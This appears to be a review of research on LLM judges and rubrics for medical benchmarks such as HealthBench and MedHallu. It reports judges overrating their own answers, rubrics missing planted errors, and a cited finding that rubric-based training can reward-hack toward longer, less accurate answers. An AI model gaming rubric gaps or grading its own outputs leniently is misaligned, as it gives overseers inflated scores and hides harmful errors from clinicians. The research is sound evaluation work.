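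From a subset of 1,000 questions, the team kept the 490 whose correct answers made sense without the paper. Many of the others referred to "our findings", which would have let a judge recognise the correct answer by its style. Three judges graded both answers with each of three rubrics:

- a generic rubric of 12 criteria, the same for every question, such as "The response must be medically accurate"
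- OpenRubrics, in which a model writes about 8 criteria for each question but words them as general principles
- RubricHub, in which models write about 29 detailed criteria for each question, most of them naming specific facts

The table gives the paired AUROC for all the questions, with the figure for the hard ones in brackets.

| Judge | Generic | OpenRubrics | RubricHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.583 (0.397) | 0.626 (0.513) | 0.785 (0.736) |
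| Llama3-70B | 0.649 (0.500) | 0.658 (0.582) | 0.817 (0.767) |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.794 (0.641) | 0.669 (0.580) | 0.826 (0.792) |

With the generic rubric, GPT-4.1 did much better than Qwen3-14B, which preferred the false answer more often than the correct one on hard questions. RubricHub's detailed criteria narrowed the gap between the two models from 0.21 to 0.04 and made Qwen3-14B almost as good as GPT-4.1 was with the generic rubric.

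Writing criteria for each question doesn't help by itself, though. The criteria have to state facts that the judge can look for. GPT-4.1 did worse with OpenRubrics than with the generic rubric, probably because the generic one included an explicit instruction to check for factual errors.

To test the role of these facts, the team removed every criterion that a reference book could settle, which was 79% of RubricHub's criteria for the hard questions. GPT-4.1's AUROC on those questions fell from 0.792 to 0.662, and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. Part of this change may come from cutting the rubrics from about 29 criteria to 6, since shorter rubrics produce more ties. The team didn't remove an equal number of criteria at random for comparison. When the two scores differed, the remaining criteria favoured the correct answer 76% of the time, compared with 80% for the full rubric, so the factual criteria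 helped mainly by breaking ties in favour of the correct answer.

MedHallu is also an unusually easy test for detailed rubrics. RubricHub's models had access to the rest of the abstract that the correct answer came from, so their criteria often contained the information the judge needed. A much simpler program, which only checks whether one text follows from another, did nearly as well by comparing each answer with the abstract. A physician writing a rubric for a real patient's question has no such text.

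Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation*, ran a test closer to that situation. Their system searches trusted medical sites, splits what it finds into separate facts, and turns them into criteria. They used GPT-4.1 to plant one error in each of a set of good HealthBench replies, and also used it as the judge. With their rubrics, the original outscored the altered reply 7.8 percentage points more often than with rubrics written directly by GPT-4o. This suggests that specific facts help even if they don't come from the text behind the correct answer. But the planted errors included missing warnings and changes in urgency, which Farrow and colleagues found to be among the easier errors to anticipate.

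These results are somewhat encouraging for anyone who has to use a weaker judge to grade a stronger model's answers. A detailed rubric can supply knowledge that the judge lacks, as an expert's reference answer did for Krumdick and colleagues' judges. Judges also agree more on specific criteria. On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same verdict on 87.6% of the question-specific criteria and 70.7% of those shared across questions.

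A rubric helps the judge only on the points it covers. A stronger model may recommend a newer drug or suggest a diagnosis that the rubric's writer never considered, and the judge must then rely on its own knowledge. A weaker judge is most likely to miss a mistake in these cases.

Farrow and colleagues found some evidence that a stronger model's errors are harder to catch. They planted errors in answers from three models and had GPT-4.1 grade all the answers.

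| Model that wrote the answer | HealthBench score | Wins | Ties | Losses | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.607 | 30.8% | 59.9% | 9.3% | 0.608 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.534 | 38.8% | 46.6% | 14.6% | 0.621 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 0.185 | 46.7% | 39.3% | 14.0% | 0.664 |

A planted error was least likely to lower the score of o3, the model with the best HealthBench score. Length explains roughly two-fifths of the differences between the models, because o3's answers are more than twice as long as OpenBioLLM's and errors in longer answers are missed more often. The team couldn't explain the rest. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and o3 and Kimi K3 are close together. If the pattern holds, each mistake lowers a better model's score by less, so the judge overrates that model. Incomplete reference answers have the opposite effect, because they lead judges to reject more of a better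 model's correct answers.

### Two remedies and their false alarms

The simplest remedy is to tell the judge what kinds of error to look for. Farrow and colleagues wrote a new rubric with one criterion for each of the 13 types, and GPT-4.1 applied it to the HealthBench answers. It caught 90.6% of the invented evidence, 86.4% of the needless urgency and 61.8% of the wrong treatments. But a criterion that names a type of error doesn't give the judge the right dose, and GPT-4.1 caught only 30.8% of the wrong doses, 16.7% of the wrong thresholds and 2.2% of the omitted steps.

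The false alarm rate on the original answers was under 2% for 12 of the 13 criteria. The exception was failing to ask for more information, which GPT-4.1 marked as met in about 45% of the originals.

A further check undermined the impressive result for invented evidence. The team replaced the invented studies in 30 answers with real ones published after 2024, and GPT-4.1 still labeled 29 of them fabricated. In some cases its stated reason was that the study was dated 2026, which was in the future. It also rejected 8 of 10 real studies from before 2024, so its outdated knowledge doesn't fully explain the errors. It seems to have treated almost any specific study in these answers as fake, so a model would lose points for citing genuine research.

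The other remedy was to look up the claims in an answer, for which the team built a simplified version of SAFE, a fact-checking method from Google DeepMind. GPT-4.1 splits an answer into claims, about 32 on average, turns each into a Google search, and decides whether the results support it. The team tried this on 380 HealthBench pairs that the rubric had scored as ties. They excluded omissions because a missing claim can't be looked up.

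The checker picked out the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of cases and flagged 87.5% of those claims as unsupported, so it caught about 78% of the errors overall. It did especially well on some error types that rubrics miss. Of the errors it picked out, it flagged 93.8% of the wrong doses and all of the invented evidence.

However, it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. The paper is ambiguous about what this figure measures. The main text presents it as the share of original answers with flagged claims, while the caption of the results table describes a check on the original version of the altered claim. If the caption is right, the checker rejected more than half of these claims as o3 first wrote them, and a flag is weak evidence that a claim is wrong. If the main text is right, the rate per claim could be much lower, because an answer with 32 claims counts even if only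 one is flagged.

Some of those flags may also have been correct, since nobody had verified the original answers. Clinicians would need to check a sample of the flagged claims to find out. Until then, the checker could help select claims for expert review, but deducting points for every flag might penalize accurate answers.

### Whether missed errors change a ranking

The planted errors are artificial, so the tie rates don't show how often rubrics miss the mistakes that models make on their own. A model that gets a dose wrong may have misunderstood the case and made other mistakes that the rubric does cover. The mix of errors is artificial too. Invented evidence makes up 436 of the 1,921 HealthBench pairs because many answers had room for it, so its share doesn't reflect how often o3 invents studies. However, planting errors isolates one error from everything else, which a collection of natural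 mistakes couldn't do.

Even if rubrics miss natural errors as often as planted ones, a benchmark may still rank models correctly. Its score is an average over many answers, so a single wrong dose should barely change it. The ranking holds if the models make wrong-dose errors equally often, or if the model that makes fewer of them is also better at what the rubric covers.

The ranking becomes unreliable when models differ mainly in what the rubric misses. Suppose one model gives a wrong dose in 20 of 1,000 answers and another in 100, and they are otherwise equally good. On HealthBench, a planted wrong dose lowered the score in about 20% of pairs and raised it in about 12%. The second model's 80 extra wrong doses would lower the score of only about seven more answers than they would raise. The two models would get nearly equal benchmark scores, although the second gives wrong doses five times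 as often.

Training could create this kind of difference, because a model trained on rubric scores gets no reward for avoiding errors that the rubric doesn't cover. Farrow and colleagues cite *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* as evidence that such training can make answers more complete but less accurate. A longer answer has more chances to meet the criteria, but also more chances to include an error that no criterion covers, such as a wrong dose.

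## How the structure of a rubric changes scores in HealthBench Professional

Even when every fact in a rubric is right, the way the rubric divides its points can distort the score. This is easy to see in HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI published in April 2026, because its rubrics are short. Its 525 conversations have only 1,135 criteria, about two each, so the wording of one criterion can decide most of a conversation's score.

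### What the benchmark measures

OpenAI released HealthBench Professional alongside ChatGPT for Clinicians. TechTarget's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* lists its three kinds of task as consultations about a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. Physicians wrote both the conversations and the rubrics. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that in about a third of the examples, doctors were trying to expose weaknesses in the models. OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5, so a score of 50 doesn't mean a model handles only half of ordinary clinical questions well.

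At launch, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 out of 100, or 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians. Physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. The Decoder points out that OpenAI built both the benchmark and the product that scored highest, but other groups have found the benchmark useful. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that combines medical benchmarks into one index, tested eight models on the original HealthBench and on HealthBench Professional. It dropped the original because the scores barely separated the models, and kept HealthBench Professional.

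HealthBench Professional scores a conversation as HealthBench does and then adjusts for length, using a formula that the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) sets out for scores between 0 and 1:

adjusted score = score − 0.0000294 × (length in characters − 2,000)

The length adjustment leaves the score of a 2,000-character answer unchanged and subtracts about 3 points out of 100 for every further 1,000 characters. This changes the gaps between models whose answers differ in length. KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,400 characters and GPT-5.6 Sol's about 3,100. GPT-5.6 Sol led KMed-31B by 16 points after the adjustment, but would have led by about 12 without it.

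### Eight faults in rubrics

The length adjustment is deliberate, but other features of a rubric can change scores unintentionally. *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) lists eight common faults in rubrics. Three experts examined 85 rubrics for tasks such as instruction following, coding, creative writing and research, and revised the list until they found no new kinds of fault. The table lists the faults and shows how well the experts agreed on which rubrics had each one.

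| Fault | A rubric has this fault if | Experts' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | it asks for a "clear" or "professional" answer without explaining what counts | 0.59 |
| Non-atomic | one criterion bundles several requirements and allows no partial credit | 0.54 |
| Ungrounded | it asks whether the totals are correct but doesn't give the correct totals | 0.73 |
| Misaligned or rigid | it demands something the task doesn't need, such as academic citations in a haiku | 0.57 |
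| Missing criteria | it ignores a requirement, such as the subject line of an email | 0.69 |
| Hackable | an answer can get top marks by adding more tips or citations, whatever their quality | 0.74 |
| Low-signal | good and bad answers get nearly the same score | 0.86 |
| Redundant | two criteria reward or penalise the same thing | 0.70 |

In two sets of model-written rubrics, judges disagreed with human preferences more often when the rubric had more faults. But the correlation was only 0.16, so the number of faults is a poor guide to how well a rubric works.

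In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini used GPT-5.4 to look for faults in HealthBench Professional's rubrics. It flagged 65.4% of the criteria as misaligned or rigid, 40.7% as subjective, 29.6% as non-atomic and 23.3% as ungrounded. It also flagged 97.7% of the conversations as missing a criterion.

Those rates depend heavily on which model labels the rubrics, and no clinician has checked any of the labels. Across five models, the share of criteria flagged as non-atomic ranged from 11.4% to 29.6%, and the share of conversations with low-signal rubrics from 12.4% to 89.7%. The models also disagreed about which criteria were faulty, with an average kappa between 0.08 and 0.30, depending on the fault. When Dixit and Hosseini counted a fault only if most of the five models flagged it, the non-atomic share fell to 11.3% and the subjective share to 16.4%, but the misaligned or rigid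 share was still 55.9%.

The same models agreed closely when they judged whether an answer met a criterion, with kappas between 0.74 and 0.88. This task is much narrower than judging the rubric itself. A judge can usually tell whether an answer recommends a blood test by reading it, but deciding whether the rubric is too strict in requiring one depends on a view of what good care involves. Agreement between judges therefore can't show whether a rubric is too strict, because they may all correctly report that an answer fails a criterion that shouldn't be in it.

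### Splitting a criterion and grading again

Dixit and Hosseini tested whether one of the eight faults, bundling several requirements into one criterion, affects scores. They could identify the bundles without a model because about a third of the criteria in HealthBench Professional contain the phrase "at least one of the following" or "all of the following". They split each bundle into separate criteria, divided its points equally among them, and left the rest of the rubric unchanged. The same judge then regraded the same answers. Dixit and Hosseini call this procedure split-and-regrade.

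Suppose a physician asks for a leaflet for patients with back pain, and a 6-point criterion covers three warning signs: numbness in the groin, loss of bladder control, and weakness in both legs. The table shows the points a leaflet earns under each wording.

| Warning signs mentioned | "At least one of" | "All of" | Split into three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
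| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Splitting an "at least one of" criterion can only lower the points, and splitting an "all of" criterion can only raise them. This helps distinguish the effect of splitting from a change in the judge, because a judge that had simply become stricter or more lenient the second time would have moved scores in the same direction for both kinds of split.

Suppose the rubric has one other criterion, worth 4 points, and the leaflet meets it. If the leaflet mentions only one warning sign, it scores 10/10 with "at least one of", 4/10 with "all of", and 6/10 after the split. In a rubric with eleven criteria, as in the original HealthBench, the same change would usually affect the score less.

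Splitting a penalty changes scores in the opposite direction. Suppose a rubric takes away 6 points for recommending at least one of ibuprofen, naproxen and diclofenac to a patient with severe kidney disease, and this is split into a 2-point penalty for each drug. An answer that recommends only ibuprofen loses 6 points before the split and 2 after it, so its score goes up. If the original penalty applied only to answers that recommended all three drugs, this answer would lose nothing before the split and 2 points after it.

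### How much the scores changed

The two kinds of split moved scores in opposite directions. On conversations with an "at least one of" bundle, splitting it lowered Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score by 8.4 points when the model judged its own answers, and by 15.9 points when GPT-5.4 judged the same answers. GLM-5.2's score fell by 8.2 points. On conversations with "all of" bundles, splitting them raised scores by 18.9 points, which is more than the 15.9 points that the abstract of *Are We Grading Properly?* gives as the maximum. Averaged over the whole benchmark, the "at least one of" splits lowered scores by 3.1 to 6.0 points and the "all of" splits raised them by 2.7.

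Scores fell because some answers met only part of a bundle. In 52 of the 219 "at least one of" bundles that the researchers could examine part by part, the answer met exactly one part. Those answers had earned full credit for the bundle before the rubric's structure changed, but earned only a fraction of it afterwards.

Those tests used different judges for different models, so they can't show whether splitting changes a ranking. To test this, Dixit and Hosseini had two judges each grade six models' answers to the same 512 conversations. The table gives the scores before and after splitting all the bundles.

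| Model | Qwen3.8 27B as judge | GLM-5.3 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54.2 → 51.7 | 56.3 → 54.1 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 53.3 → 51.2 | 54.2 → 52.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 47.5 → 44.6 | 47.6 → 46.6 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 45.6 → 43.2 | 48.2 → 47.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 42.5 → 40.8 | 46.1 → 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 41.5 → 39.6 | 40.5 → 39.9 |

Every score fell, by between 0.6 and 2.9 points, because the losses from "at least one of" bundles outweighed the gains from "all of" bundles. The order of the six models stayed the same under each judge, though the judges disagree about whether GLM-5.2 or Qwen3.8 27B is better. When the researchers added a seventh model, Kimi K2.6, on the 313 conversations that all seven had answered, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash, which had been only 0.3 points apart, swapped places under one judge.

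The effect differs on LiveMedBench, the collection of real cases from the internet, where splitting "at least one of" bundles lowered scores by less than 0.6 points. Answers there met exactly one part of a bundle about 10% of the time, compared with 24% in HealthBench Professional. Penalties also make up 45% of LiveMedBench's "at least one of" bundles, so some of the gains and losses from splitting probably cancel out.

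On MentalHealthBench, splitting all the bundles raised most scores, by up to 1.8 points. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes the benchmark as a set of realistic mental health conversations, developed with more than 80 licensed experts. Penalties make up 53% of its "at least one of" bundles, compared with 11% in HealthBench Professional, so we would expect this reversal from the kidney example.

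### The same order with different distances

The stable rankings could somewhat reassure a developer who only wants to know which model is best. But a weak-to-strong experiment also needs the distances between scores to be right, because performance gap recovered (PGR) is computed from them.

Splitting can change the distances between models' scores because a model's loss or gain depends on how many parts of each bundle its answers meet. Suppose the weak supervisor's leaflet mentions one warning sign, the strong student's mentions two, and the strong ceiling's mentions all three. With "at least one of", they all get 6 points, so there is no gap to recover and PGR is undefined. With "all of", they get 0, 0 and 6, and PGR is 0. After the split, they get 2, 4 and 6, and PGR is 0.5. None of these wordings ranks a worse leaflet above a better one, but the measure of how much the student learned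 changes with the wording.

The gaps between models' scores changed far less in the real data. None of the 15 pairwise gaps among the six models changed significantly, and under either judge, the drops in any two models' scores differed by at most 1.6 points. A difference of that size could still matter in an experiment where the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling are only a few points apart.

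The six models' scores can show how sensitive PGR is to rubric structure, although the models aren't from a weak-to-strong experiment. Gemma 4 31B can stand in for the weak supervisor, GLM-5.2 for the student and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for the ceiling. Splitting the bundles then lowers PGR from 0.47 to 0.41 with Qwen3.8 27B as judge and raises it from 0.45 to 0.47 with GLM-5.3 Flash as judge, but both changes are small enough to be noise.

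Changing the judge can have a much larger effect. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in the student's place and the original rubric wording, PGR is 0.08 under Qwen3.8 27B and 0.35 under GLM-5.3 Flash. Both judges rank these three models in the same order, so comparing their rankings would not reveal this difference.

Splitting criteria might also change the gaps between scores more when the answers differ more in style. OpenAI's physicians scored 4.4 points below GPT-5.4. A busy physician may name one suitable treatment where a model lists four, and an "at least one of" criterion gives both full credit. If that criterion were split into one for each treatment, the physician would get a quarter of the points. Dixit and Hosseini regraded only models' answers, so it isn't clear how the physicians' score would change.

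### Whether the original wording is a mistake

Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that "at least one of" or "all of" may be what the physicians meant. Their experiment shows that the choice affects scores, but only clinicians can decide which better reflects the quality of an answer.

In some cases, the original wording is clearly better. One unsafe painkiller is enough to harm a patient with kidney disease, so an answer that recommends only ibuprofen should get the full penalty, not a third of it. A criterion that rewards naming at least one of three suitable antibiotics should also stay whole. The drugs are alternatives, and splitting the criterion would give the most points to an answer that recommended all three.

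"All of" can be deliberate too, for example when leaving out one step of a safety check makes the other steps useless. *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese benchmark from Zheng and colleagues, applies a similar idea to whole answers. Its main score gives no credit to an answer that meets too few of its 30 criteria; the threshold is 10.

Partial credit does make sense for the back-pain leaflet, because each warning sign could help a different patient, and a leaflet with two signs is better than a leaflet with one. Dixit and Hosseini recommend that benchmark authors write bundled requirements as separate items and divide the points among them. This is good advice for lists of this kind, but following it would make the antibiotic and painkiller criteria worse.

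Models don't seem able to reliably tell the two kinds of list apart. When GLM-5.3 Flash looked for non-atomic criteria, it flagged only 96 of the 372 that contained one of the two phrases. It may have treated the rest as legitimate or missed them. The split versions also had errors. Two other checks by models accepted 74% and 91% of a sample of 150 splits as real bundles with parts that matched the original wording. The physicians who wrote the criteria could settle most of these cases by marking each list as alternatives, joint requirements, or points that each deserve credit.

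## Judges that favour their own outputs or make the same mistakes

A well-built rubric can still produce unfair scores if the judge applies it more generously to some models' answers than to others'. The obvious worry is that a judge will favour its own answers. Pombal and colleagues measured this bias with twelve models, from a 4-billion-parameter Gemma to GPT-5. Each model wrote answers and then judged all twelve models' answers, one criterion at a time.

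### Criteria that a program can check

Self-preference is hard to measure when nobody knows the right verdicts. If GPT-5 passes more of its own answers than of other models' answers, its answers may be better. Pombal and colleagues avoided this problem by using two benchmarks in which a program can check whether each criterion is met. IFEval has 541 requests with constraints such as a ban on commas. LiveCodeBench has programming problems with hidden tests, and the team treated each test as a criterion, which gave 5,685 criteria from 177 problems. The judge reads the code and decides whether it would pass a given test, and the team can check that verdict by running the code.

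The team's measure of self-preference compares two of a judge's false-positive rates (the share of truly failed criteria that it marks as met):

self-preference ratio = false-positive rate on the judge's own outputs / average false-positive rate on unrelated models' outputs

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, so a judge that is equally lenient with all models also gets 1. The denominator leaves out models from the judge's own family, because the judge may favour those too.

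On LiveCodeBench, ten of the twelve judges had a ratio above 1, and for eight of them the difference was too large to be chance. The table shows six of the twelve judges. The last column gives an estimate, calculated from the team's counts, of how many percentage points the extra wrong passes add to the share of tests that the judge's own code appears to pass.

| Judge | Accuracy | Wrong passes, own code | Wrong passes, unrelated models' code | Ratio | Points added to own score |
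|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 | 2.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67% | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 65% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 | −0.2 |

GPT-5 has by far the largest ratio, although it is the most accurate judge. Its code failed only 337 of the 5,685 tests, and GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of those failures. These errors hardly affect its overall accuracy because they make up fewer than 0.2% of the roughly 68,000 verdicts it gave on all twelve models. If GPT-5 had wrongly passed its own failures at the same rate as those of unrelated models, it would have passed about 6 of the 337. The other 122 wrong passes raise its score by about 2 points.

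Llama 4 Maverick has a ratio of only 1.3 but gains more than 7 points. As a judge, it passes most failing code, whoever wrote it, and its own code fails six times as often as GPT-5's, so a modest difference in leniency affects many more tests. The ratio measures how unequally a judge treats models, but the error in a score also depends on how often the models fail.

Ratios on IFEval were smaller. Eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but the team considers only two of those ratios statistically significant. GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, based on 7 wrong passes out of 32 failed criteria. With 5 wrong passes, it would have been about 1.

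The problem remains when the judge and the model it grades are different models from the same family. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 wrongly passed failing code from gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, about 12 times as often as failing code from unrelated models.

### Whether strong models' mistakes are harder to see

GPT-5's code may fail in subtler ways than other models' code, in which case any judge would pass more of its failures. This is partly true, since about 65% of GPT-5's failed tests were in programs that the twelve judges together graded with less than 70% accuracy, compared with 19% of Gemma 3 4B's.

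Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped the programs by how accurately the twelve judges had graded them, and recalculated the ratio within each group. If subtle mistakes were the whole explanation, the ratio would fall to about 1. GPT-5's ratio was about 14 for programs graded with 50% to 70% accuracy and 7 for those graded with 70% to 80%. It dropped to 0 only for those graded with 80% to 90% accuracy, where GPT-5 caught all of its own failures. The result for gpt-oss-120b was less clear, with a ratio of 1.1 in the hardest of these groups and 7.4 in the easiest.

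A second check compared GPT-5 with one strong model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1 against gpt-oss-120b and 12.3 against Qwen3 235B. Each comparison used only 209 to 247 tests, so these ratios are rough, but all three are well above 1. Difficulty explains part of GPT-5's ratio of 20, but much of it remains unexplained.

The rest could come from GPT-5 repeating its own mistakes rather than preferring its own style. If it misreads a problem when it writes the code, it may misread it the same way when it judges the code. Another model's code that fails for a different reason would not benefit from this. The judges tested by Krumdick and colleagues also graded badly on questions they had answered wrongly themselves.

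Pombal and colleagues asked nine open models whether they had written each program. On LiveCodeBench, the average ratio was 1.9 for programs that the judge recognised as its own and 0.7 for those it didn't. This fits a bias towards familiar work, but it could also arise because the programs that look most like a judge's own share its misreading. Either cause makes the score too high, so the distinction hardly matters for a gold label.

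More reasoning did not lower the ratio. On IFEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 84% at its default setting to 92% when the team set a reasoning effort, even a low one, but its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6. A judge can grade its own outputs more accurately and still get a higher ratio if its accuracy improves more on other models' outputs.

### Pairwise choices and direct scores

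Pombal and colleagues also compared four ways of grading on IFEval, using the nine open models. The judge saw the same criteria in every format. Depending on the format, it graded them one by one, graded them all at once, gave a single fraction such as 3/5, or chose the better of two answers.

Pairwise choice produced clearly more self-preference than the other formats. The team suggests that a judge can recognise its own answer more easily when it sees a competing answer beside it. Direct scoring, where the judge returns the fraction, was about as biased as the rubric formats. So a rubric's advantage here seems to come from showing the judge one answer at a time, which direct scoring also does.

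Judges showed slightly more self-preference when they graded one criterion at a time than when they graded the whole list together. Pan and colleagues found that judges were also more accurate this way, so a team that follows their advice may gain accuracy but add a little bias.

### Medical answers, where no program knows the truth

No program can check the verdicts on HealthBench, so Pombal and colleagues used a majority vote of five models as the reference: Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3 235B, gpt-oss-120b and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each model a judge scored, they subtracted the reference score from the judge's score, then subtracted the judge's average difference across all twelve models. For example, if a judge scores models 6 points above the reference on average and itself 10 points above, it favours itself by 4 points.

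GPT-5 overrated its own outputs by 4.6 points out of 100. Gemma 3 4B, the smallest Gemma, overrated its own by 10.9 points and underrated Claude Haiku 4.5's by 5.0. As a result, Gemma 3 4B's grades put Haiku nearly 14 points behind it, although the vote put Haiku about 2 points ahead.

Most of the other judges favoured themselves much less, and some didn't favour themselves at all. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave itself 1.5 extra points, and Llama 4 Scout gave itself 2.6. Five of the twelve judges, including the two larger Gemmas, scored themselves slightly lower than their general leniency would predict. A developer therefore can't correct for self-preference by subtracting the same amount from every judge's score for itself.

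Pombal and colleagues also looked for criteria that make the bias worse. Negative criteria, which describe a fault, make it slightly worse than positive ones do. They raise the odds that a judge overrates an answer by about 8% more when the answer is its own. The estimates were larger for conversations about emergency referrals and global health, where the odds roughly doubled. The estimate for communication was larger still, but so imprecise that the true effect could be anywhere from slight to very large.

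The weak point of these results is the reference, which comes from a vote by five models rather than physicians and can be wrong about which replies deserve credit. Pombal and colleagues argue that the vote also makes self-preference look smaller than it is, because the panel includes a model from every judge's family. When they removed the judge's family from the panel, GPT-5's self-preference ratio on HealthBench rose from 1.54 to 1.67.

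That check doesn't rule out the opposite error, that the vote scored GPT-5's replies too low. The vote ranked those replies best, and most of the weaker judges scored them 3 to 13 points lower than their general leniency would predict. If some voters also missed merits in the replies, GPT-5 deserved part of its bonus. Physicians would have to grade a sample of the disputed criteria to find out how much.

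Newer judges show the same tendency in another medical test, which also lacks physicians' verdicts. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted to a medical search service. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered every question. Each model then ranked all eight answers, which were not labelled by model.

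The team compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave it. Both ranks are for the same answer, so its quality doesn't explain the difference. All eight judges favoured themselves, by 1.22 places on average. For example, a judge would typically rank its own answer third when the others ranked it just below fourth on average.

The rubric made little difference to self-preference. In the main test, judges first scored each answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, usefulness, sources, ease of checking and completeness. When Ansari and colleagues removed these criteria on 100 of the questions, judges still favoured their own answers. Naming the author of each answer reduced self-preference by only 0.09 places. Self-preference was about half as large in conversations with a simulated patient as in the single answers.

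These broad scales are very different from HealthBench's yes-or-no criteria, and ranking eight answers side by side is closer to a pairwise choice, the format in which Pombal and colleagues found the most bias. The result is therefore weak evidence about specific criteria, but it does show that hiding who wrote each answer doesn't protect against bias.

### What a jury removes

A common remedy is a jury, a panel of judges from different companies that decides by majority vote. Each judge has only one vote, so its bias towards its own outputs should matter less.

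Pombal and colleagues tested a jury of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 235B. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio for GPT-5's code fell from 20.2 when GPT-5 judged alone to 4.2 when the jury voted. For Claude Sonnet 4.5's code, it fell from 1.8 to 1.3. On IFEval, no individual reduction was large enough to rule out chance.

A ratio of 4.2 is still large, and GPT-5's single vote can't produce it. The jury passes a failing program only if at least two judges from other families pass it, and those judges have no obvious reason to favour GPT-5. More likely, GPT-5's mistakes are hard to see and several judges miss the same ones.

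Pombal and colleagues found direct evidence that judges make the same mistakes. They looked at tests that all twelve models had failed, where the right verdict is always "not met". If the judges erred independently, they would agree no more than chance predicts. Their agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha (which works like kappa but allows more than two raters), was 0.15 on LiveCodeBench and 0.31 on IFEval, so they were wrongly passing some of the same failures. The IFEval figure comes from only five criteria, each applied to twelve answers.

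They also conclude that having good judges on a jury matters more than having judges from different model families. Their regression doesn't support this, because it predicts the average of the members' individual ratios, not the jury's ratio after voting. Juries with more accurate members had higher average ratios, as one would expect when GPT-5 is among the members.

### How many independent votes a jury has

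The case for taking a majority vote among judges assumes that they err independently. If nine such judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 98% of the time, and a majority vote of three is right about 90% of the time. If all nine make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as one judge.

Real juries fall between these extremes, and a standard formula from survey statistics shows where. If *n* judges have an average correlation of *r* between their errors, they are worth this many independent judges:

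effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With ten judges and a correlation of 0.2, this gives 10 / 2.8, or about 3.6. Adding more judges soon adds little, because the result can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 5 at this correlation, and even a thousand judges give slightly less than that.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that its panel of ten open models is worth 3.5 independent judges, so even a unanimous verdict counts as only three or four independent votes. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not fully explain the shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a lower figure, 2.0 to 2.5, for nine judges from seven model families on three sets of language questions. Weighting the judges differently didn't help, because weighting can't add information missing from all the votes.

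A team that sees nine judges agree may treat their verdict as a gold label, although it has about as much evidence as two independent judges would give. Counting each vote as an independent observation also makes a difference between two models look more certain than it is.

### Clearer criteria bring judges together but not closer to people

Judges may also disagree because a criterion is vague. If so, a team could use their disagreements to find the vague criteria and rewrite them, without paying experts for any verdicts. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this idea in three steps:

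1. A model splits the rubric into small criteria, and five judges from three companies apply them to a set of practice cases.
2. A program picks the criteria on which the judges disagree most.
3. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrites those criteria after reading the disputed cases and the judges' reasons.

As a control, the same editor rewrote an equal number of criteria chosen at random from the rest. The main test used SummEval, a set of news summaries that three experts had rated from 1 to 5 on qualities such as coherence. The table shows agreement among the judges (Krippendorff's alpha) and the jury's agreement with the experts' ratings (Kendall's tau). Kendall's tau compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical.

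| Rubric | Agreement among judges | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Disputed criteria rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Random criteria rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

Rewriting the disputed criteria made the judges agree more with each other, while rewriting random criteria did not. But the jury's grades got no closer to the experts' grades. They were slightly closer after the random edits than after the targeted ones, though that difference could be chance.

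The likely reason is that the judges' disagreements show where a criterion has two readings, but not which reading the experts had in mind. Suppose a criterion says that a summary should contain only important information, and the judges disagree about whether a quotation counts. The editor could rule that quotations are unimportant, and all five judges could then apply the rule consistently, even if the experts liked quotations. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find the unclear criteria, then deciding what those criteria should mean by asking people or checking the instructions the experts worked from.

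On HealthBench, the procedure did not detectably change agreement among the judges or with physicians. It had less chance to change agreement there because it rewrote only 5 of the 34 shared criteria, which covered 15% of the cases. Physicians also disagree with each other, which limits how much any rewording could achieve. The procedure also had no clear effect on a set of chat replies (USR). Three of the five judges were Claude models, as was the editor, so a more varied panel might respond differently to the edits.

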